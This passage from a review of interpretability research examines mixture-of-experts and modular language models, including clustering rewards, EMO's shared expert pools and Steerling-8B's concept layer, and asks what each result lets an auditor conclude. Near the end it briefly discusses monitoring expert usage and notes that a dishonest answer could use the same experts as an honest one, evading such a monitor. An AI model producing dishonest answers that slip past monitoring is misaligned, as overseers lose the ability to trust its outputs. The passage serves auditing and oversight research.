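Most of these findings can be true together. An expert could have one neuron that detects LaTeX superscripts and hundreds that do other things. A search for the best probe would find that neuron. If the expert has its largest effects when closing brackets, its label would be about brackets. The router may also send it text about injuries and diodes, to which it makes smaller changes. The positions of the tokens in the residual stream would determine all these routing choices.

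The real disagreement is about how much of an expert's work falls under its main theme. Nobody has measured this directly. One way would be to take a random sample of the tokens an expert processes, weight each by the expert's effect on the model's predictions, and find what share of the total weight comes from tokens that fit the theme.

Until then, the evidence supports different conclusions depending on what the researchers measured.

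| What the researchers measured | What an auditor could conclude | What would not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one neuron detects a concept (Herbst and colleagues) | There is a good place to monitor that concept | Most neurons in the model are as clear |
| Where an expert has its largest effects (Herbst and colleagues) | The expert can do the job in the label | It does nothing else |
| Which features lead the router to an expert (Lasy and colleagues) | Roughly when the expert will run | What it will do when it runs |
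| Which experts produce a feature (Zhuo and colleagues) | Which one or two experts to examine first | Removing them would remove the behaviour |
| Which neurons matter for a subject (Zhou and colleagues) | Which neurons to test by switching them off | The expert around them has the same subject |

An expert that affects one behaviour may also affect others, which is especially important for safety. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused harmful requests. An auditor could use this method to find experts that contribute to refusals. But it would not show whether other parts of the model also contribute, or whether those experts have unrelated functions that a developer could damage by changing them.

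The bracket-closing expert would fail the third check even if its label were perfectly accurate, because it has access to everything in the residual stream, including information unrelated to brackets.

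## Models trained to be modular

The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can specialise in anything that improves predictions. The modules in networks with a wiring cost were also a by-product, because training penalised connections rather than a lack of modules. A developer can instead reward modularity directly during training, or impose a rule that makes it likely.

Rewarding modularity during training is more direct than penalizing connections, but it changes what an auditor can learn from a modularity score. Modules that appear because connections are penalized may reflect something about the task, such as the two sides of the artificial retina. If training rewards a high score, a high score mostly shows that the reward worked, so the useful evidence has to come from testing what the modules do.

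### Rewarding separate clusters

Filan and colleagues, who found only weak clusters in ordinary networks, also tried adding a reward for clustering to the training loss and starting from weights that were already clustered. Their fully connected networks became easier to divide into clusters, with little loss of accuracy.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler reward and looked more closely at what the clusters did. They measure how well a matrix of weights divides into clusters by

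C = sum of squared weights inside clusters / sum of all squared weights

With k clusters of equal size, C is about 1/k if the weights are unrelated to the clusters and 1 if no connection crosses between them. Training minimizes the prediction loss minus λC, where λ sets how strongly training favors separation. Golechha and colleagues fixed the clusters before training by dividing the neurons on each side of the matrix into four equal blocks, and the network learns what to put in each block.

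Without this reward, the clusters were weak or absent. The best division of a small image classifier into two clusters had a C of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. In Pythia-70m, a division into four clusters had a C of 0.24, no better than the chance value of 0.25. After two rounds of fine-tuning with the reward, Pythia's C was 0.97.

The separation is less complete than that figure suggests, because small weights add very little to the sum once they are squared. With four clusters, three quarters of the possible connections run between clusters. At a C of 0.97, a typical weight between clusters is about a ninth the size of one within a cluster, but there are three times as many of them. If both kinds of weight have similarly shaped distributions, roughly a quarter of the total absolute weight is still between clusters. In the language models, the reward covered only the MLP matrices, so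 attention layers could still mix information from different clusters.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether clusters specialised by switching off one cluster at a time, and then all but one. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one cluster was necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising trucks. But clusters in a network trained without the reward also specialised in certain classes. They also fine-tuned a language model, Gemma-1B, on chemistry questions. Its clusters hardly specialised in any category of question with or without the reward, and the model performed worse with the reward.

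The GPT-2 results are hard to use because the paper's main text and appendix give opposite interpretations of them. According to the main text, for most examples only one or two clusters of the modular model can each handle the example alone, while in the ordinary model three or four often can. According to the appendix, three clusters of the modular model can often each handle an example alone, while the ordinary model more often needs several clusters together.

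The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues repeatedly deleted connections that did not help the network recognise a given class, then counted the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average, so the reward made them about 38% smaller. Removing connections between clusters cannot directly explain this, because by the paper's count those connections are only 0.4% of the network's 271,424 weights. (Four equal clusters in a layer of 64 by 64 neurons would put the figure nearer 1%, which is still too small to explain the difference.) The reward seems to have changed how the network's computation is organised.

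Smaller circuits are easier to examine, but Drori showed in sparse transformers that pruning can produce small circuits that the full model does not use. Golechha and colleagues did not test whether their circuits predict the full network's behaviour on new kinds of image. They also measured circuit size only in small image classifiers, because deleting connections one by one takes too long in a language model.

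Another of their experiments shows more clearly that a modular network can still be hard to understand. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, and it solved the task with every component completely divided into clusters. Yet its internal representation of the numbers had nearly the same Fourier pattern as an ordinary network's, so it apparently learned the same unfamiliar method. An analyst would have fewer connections to search but would still have to recognize that the network was using a Fourier transform.

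Golechha and colleagues argue that clusters should also reduce superposition, because a layer split into small blocks has room for exponentially fewer nearly independent directions. This assumes that each feature stays inside one block, which removing the connections between blocks in a single matrix does not guarantee, since a feature could still be a pattern of activity across several blocks. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the modules did not bring the expected interpretability benefits, and suggest that four clusters per layer may be the wrong level of detail.

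### One pool of experts for each document

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min instead guided what the modules would have in common by making all the tokens in a document share a limited set of experts. Most documents have one subject, so experts that are often used together should come to cover related subjects. The documents don't need subject labels such as chemistry or law, and the subjects don't have to be fixed in advance.

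The rule has three steps:

1. Average the router's probabilities for each expert over all the tokens in the document.
2. Put the d experts with the highest averages in the document's pool, and set the probabilities of all other experts to zero.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and let each token choose its experts from the pool as usual.

Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one. The router's probabilities for a two-token document might be as follows.

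| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The pool consists of A and B. The second token would have used D in an ordinary model, but now it has to use B, whose rescaled probability is 0.8, so the token trains B instead of D.

The pool size is a compromise. A pool with only as many experts as each token uses gives every token in a document the same experts, while a pool of all the experts makes the model an ordinary MoE. Wang and colleagues first fixed the size at 32, but the model then worked best with exactly 32 experts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, a model from a shorter training run scored 36.6% with 32 experts and 33.6% with all of them. They therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document,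 from 8 to 127. A separate model trained this way scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

The pool rule also conflicts with load balancing over only a few documents, because such balancing pushes each document's tokens to spread over all the experts. Training was unstable when Wang and colleagues balanced the load this way, so they balanced it over many documents at once.

### What the rule costs the full model

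The main EMO model has 14 billion weights and uses 1 billion for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, one of which processes every token, and uses 8 per token. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. They also trained an ordinary MoE with the same architecture on the same data, which makes this one of the better-controlled comparisons of modular and ordinary language models.

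The paper describes the two full models as matching in performance, and their scores are close. The table also includes smaller training runs on 130 billion tokens. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Ordinary, 130 billion | EMO, 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
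| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO did slightly better on MMLU and slightly worse on everything else, in both pairs of models. One such difference could be chance, but the repeated pattern suggests that the pool rule slightly lowers performance, by up to about two points. Training with almost all weights set to zero lowers it far more.

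### Keeping a quarter of the experts

To test whether groups of experts could work alone, Wang and colleagues divided the exam questions by subject. For each subject, they ran some of the questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by the average probability the router assigned them, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. They then tested the reduced model on other questions from the same subject.

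With a quarter of its experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for the ordinary model. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 points and the ordinary model about 15. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would leave the ordinary model at about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. With only 8 experts left, the ordinary model's answers to school mathematics problems degenerated into strings such as "2005 2005 2005", while EMO still wrote coherent sentences, though not always correct ones.

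The next table gives EMO's scores with different numbers of experts. The last column is for a model trained as an ordinary MoE on 1 trillion tokens, with the pool rule applied only in the final 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Rule added at the end, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
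| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

The last column shows the effect of adding the rule for the last 5% of training. With a quarter of the experts, this model lost 3.5 points, which is much closer to EMO's loss than to the ordinary model's. Developers might therefore be able to make a finished MoE model more modular without starting again, although EMO's small subsets were still clearly better.

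Controls support the result. As fewer experts were kept, randomly chosen ones soon did no better than guessing, so the choice of experts matters. The ordinary model still performed poorly when a more elaborate method chose its experts. For EMO, a single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to identify the right experts.

Subsets did worse on the exam's "other" category, a mixture of questions that fit no subject. In the smaller training runs, EMO subsets of 32 and 8 experts scored lower on these questions than models of those sizes trained from scratch, but did as well or better on ordinary subjects. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages. They reasonably argue that a model with localised abilities should struggle when a few experts have to cover everything. However, the losses of 1 and 3 points therefore apply only to fairly well-defined subjects.

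The rule also changed which tokens used similar experts. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the router's probabilities alone, and a language model described the groups. In the ordinary model, the groups were categories such as prepositions and definite articles. In EMO, they were subjects such as health, film and music reviews, and US elections. Tokens from one document tend to fall in one group partly because the rule forces them to share experts. The sharing of experts between different documents on the same subject is more informative, because the rule doesn't require it.

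This partly meets the first of the four checks, that an analyst can locate a part without knowing the answer. Subjects emerged from the grouping without subject labels. However, Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups, 32, in advance, and the early layers showed little division by subject even in EMO.

### What a usable subset proves

Suppose a developer keeps only 32 of a model's 128 experts for chemistry and finds that the model still answers chemistry questions well. This shows that those experts, together with the attention layers and other non-expert parts of the model, are sufficient for chemistry. An auditor would usually also want to know whether those experts do anything else, and whether the other 96 can answer chemistry questions without them.

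Wang and colleagues report neither test. One is to run the chemistry subset on questions about law and history and measure how far its scores fall. The other is to delete the chemistry experts and test the model on chemistry. The model should then be fine-tuned briefly on chemistry and tested again, because an ability that returns after a little training was probably still partly there.

The subsets seem to overlap a good deal. The MMLU averages cover 16 subjects, and keeping 32 experts for each takes 512 selections per layer. Each layer has only 128 experts, so an expert belongs to four subsets on average. Deleting the chemistry experts would therefore probably damage other subjects too. With 8 experts per subject, each expert would belong to one subset on average and the subsets could in principle be separate, but at that size EMO's MMLU score falls from 42.8% to 36.1%. MMLU also leaves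 out most of what a language model learns, such as how to write a film review, and those abilities need experts too.

The discarded experts may also store some chemistry knowledge. Wang and colleagues drew pool sizes evenly between 8 and 127, so half of the training documents could use at least 68 experts. Many chemistry documents would therefore have trained experts that a later selection of 32 leaves out. The random sizes made the subsets more flexible, but probably also spread each subject across more experts. One expert and all the attention layers process every document, so deleting the other experts cannot remove anything stored in those parts.

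Wang and colleagues suggest using modules for safety. A developer could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content in a children's application, or restrict access to those with dangerous biomedical knowledge. These are proposals for future work, and the subset test does not directly support them. It shows that a model can keep its knowledge of a subject with few experts, but safety would require the model to lose that knowledge when certain experts are removed. Golechha and colleagues mention gradient routing, a method designed to make abilities removable. Developers choose which part of the network learns a task so that they can remove the ability later, which requires them to know before training which abilities they will want to remove.

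A second proposal is to monitor which experts a model uses. If it activates experts associated with creative writing while answering a mathematics question, a developer could look more closely at the answer. Wang and colleagues found that EMO usually settles into a pattern of expert use after the first token of a document and often keeps to it, which should make unusual patterns easier to notice. But they did not test whether such mismatches accompany wrong or dishonest answers. A dishonest answer about chemistry might also use the same experts as an honest one.

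The pool rule does little to help a model pass the third check, on limited inputs and outputs, because each expert still has access to the whole residual stream. It also doesn't simplify the computation inside an expert. EMO gives an auditor better-defined groups of experts to examine, but each group of 32 contains about a quarter of the model's expert weights.

### Experts for single concepts, and a layer of named ones

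Other designs aim at much smaller units. Monet, as Golechha and colleagues describe it, trains monosemantic experts, each meant to handle one kind of input, and learns which inputs to send to each expert without people assigning them. *EMO* groups it with MoE-X, another design for interpretable experts, and notes that such methods do not ensure that a subset of experts can work alone. Making concepts clear is a different goal from making subsets usable. In ordinary MoE models, Herbst and colleagues found neurons close to single concepts, but Wang and colleagues could not separate the experts by subject without severe losses.

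A large attempt from August 2026 builds in named concepts instead of modules. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or Mediterranean cuisine. Between the last transformer layer and the output, they inserted a layer that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum:

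state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are directions the model learns for itself, and there are three times as many of them as named ones. The output step is linear, so the score of every possible next word also splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. A researcher can therefore calculate in advance how removing a concept at this point would change the score, which is a strong form of the fourth check, but only for this step.

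Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improves as models grow, based on four measures: how well the model detects the labelled concepts, how little the named and unnamed parts overlap statistically, how much of the output passes through concepts instead of the remainder, and whether the words a concept promotes fit its name. All four improved with more computation in a series of smaller models, but none tests whether a person can predict what the model will do on new text.

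Steerling-8B scored 0.876 on the third measure, which is the easiest to misread because it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. If the named concepts contributed 1 unit to a word's score, the unnamed ones 7 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 8/9, or about 0.89, even though named concepts contributed only a ninth of the total. Dropping the remainder from the model would raise the measure to 1 without making the model any easier to interpret. On the fourth measure, a language model rated the match between concepts and their words at 3.77 out of 5 on average.

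The separation between named and unnamed concepts also weakened sharply in the final third of the main training run, after holding until then. A late version of the model did not respond reliably when the researchers tried to steer it by adjusting concepts. They attribute the weaker separation to a training schedule that hid too much of the text from the model and relied less and less on the true concept labels, and the unreliable steering to the absence of steering during training. Their small experiments had not shown the loss of separation, so testing such designs only at small scale can miss problems like this.

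This design seems to reduce the model's ability moderately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the concept layer holds only about 4% of the weights. The rest is a transformer whose components are as hard to separate as before, and Madsen and colleagues "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". An auditor could see that the concept of sports raised a word's score, but not how the transformer computed that the text was about sports.
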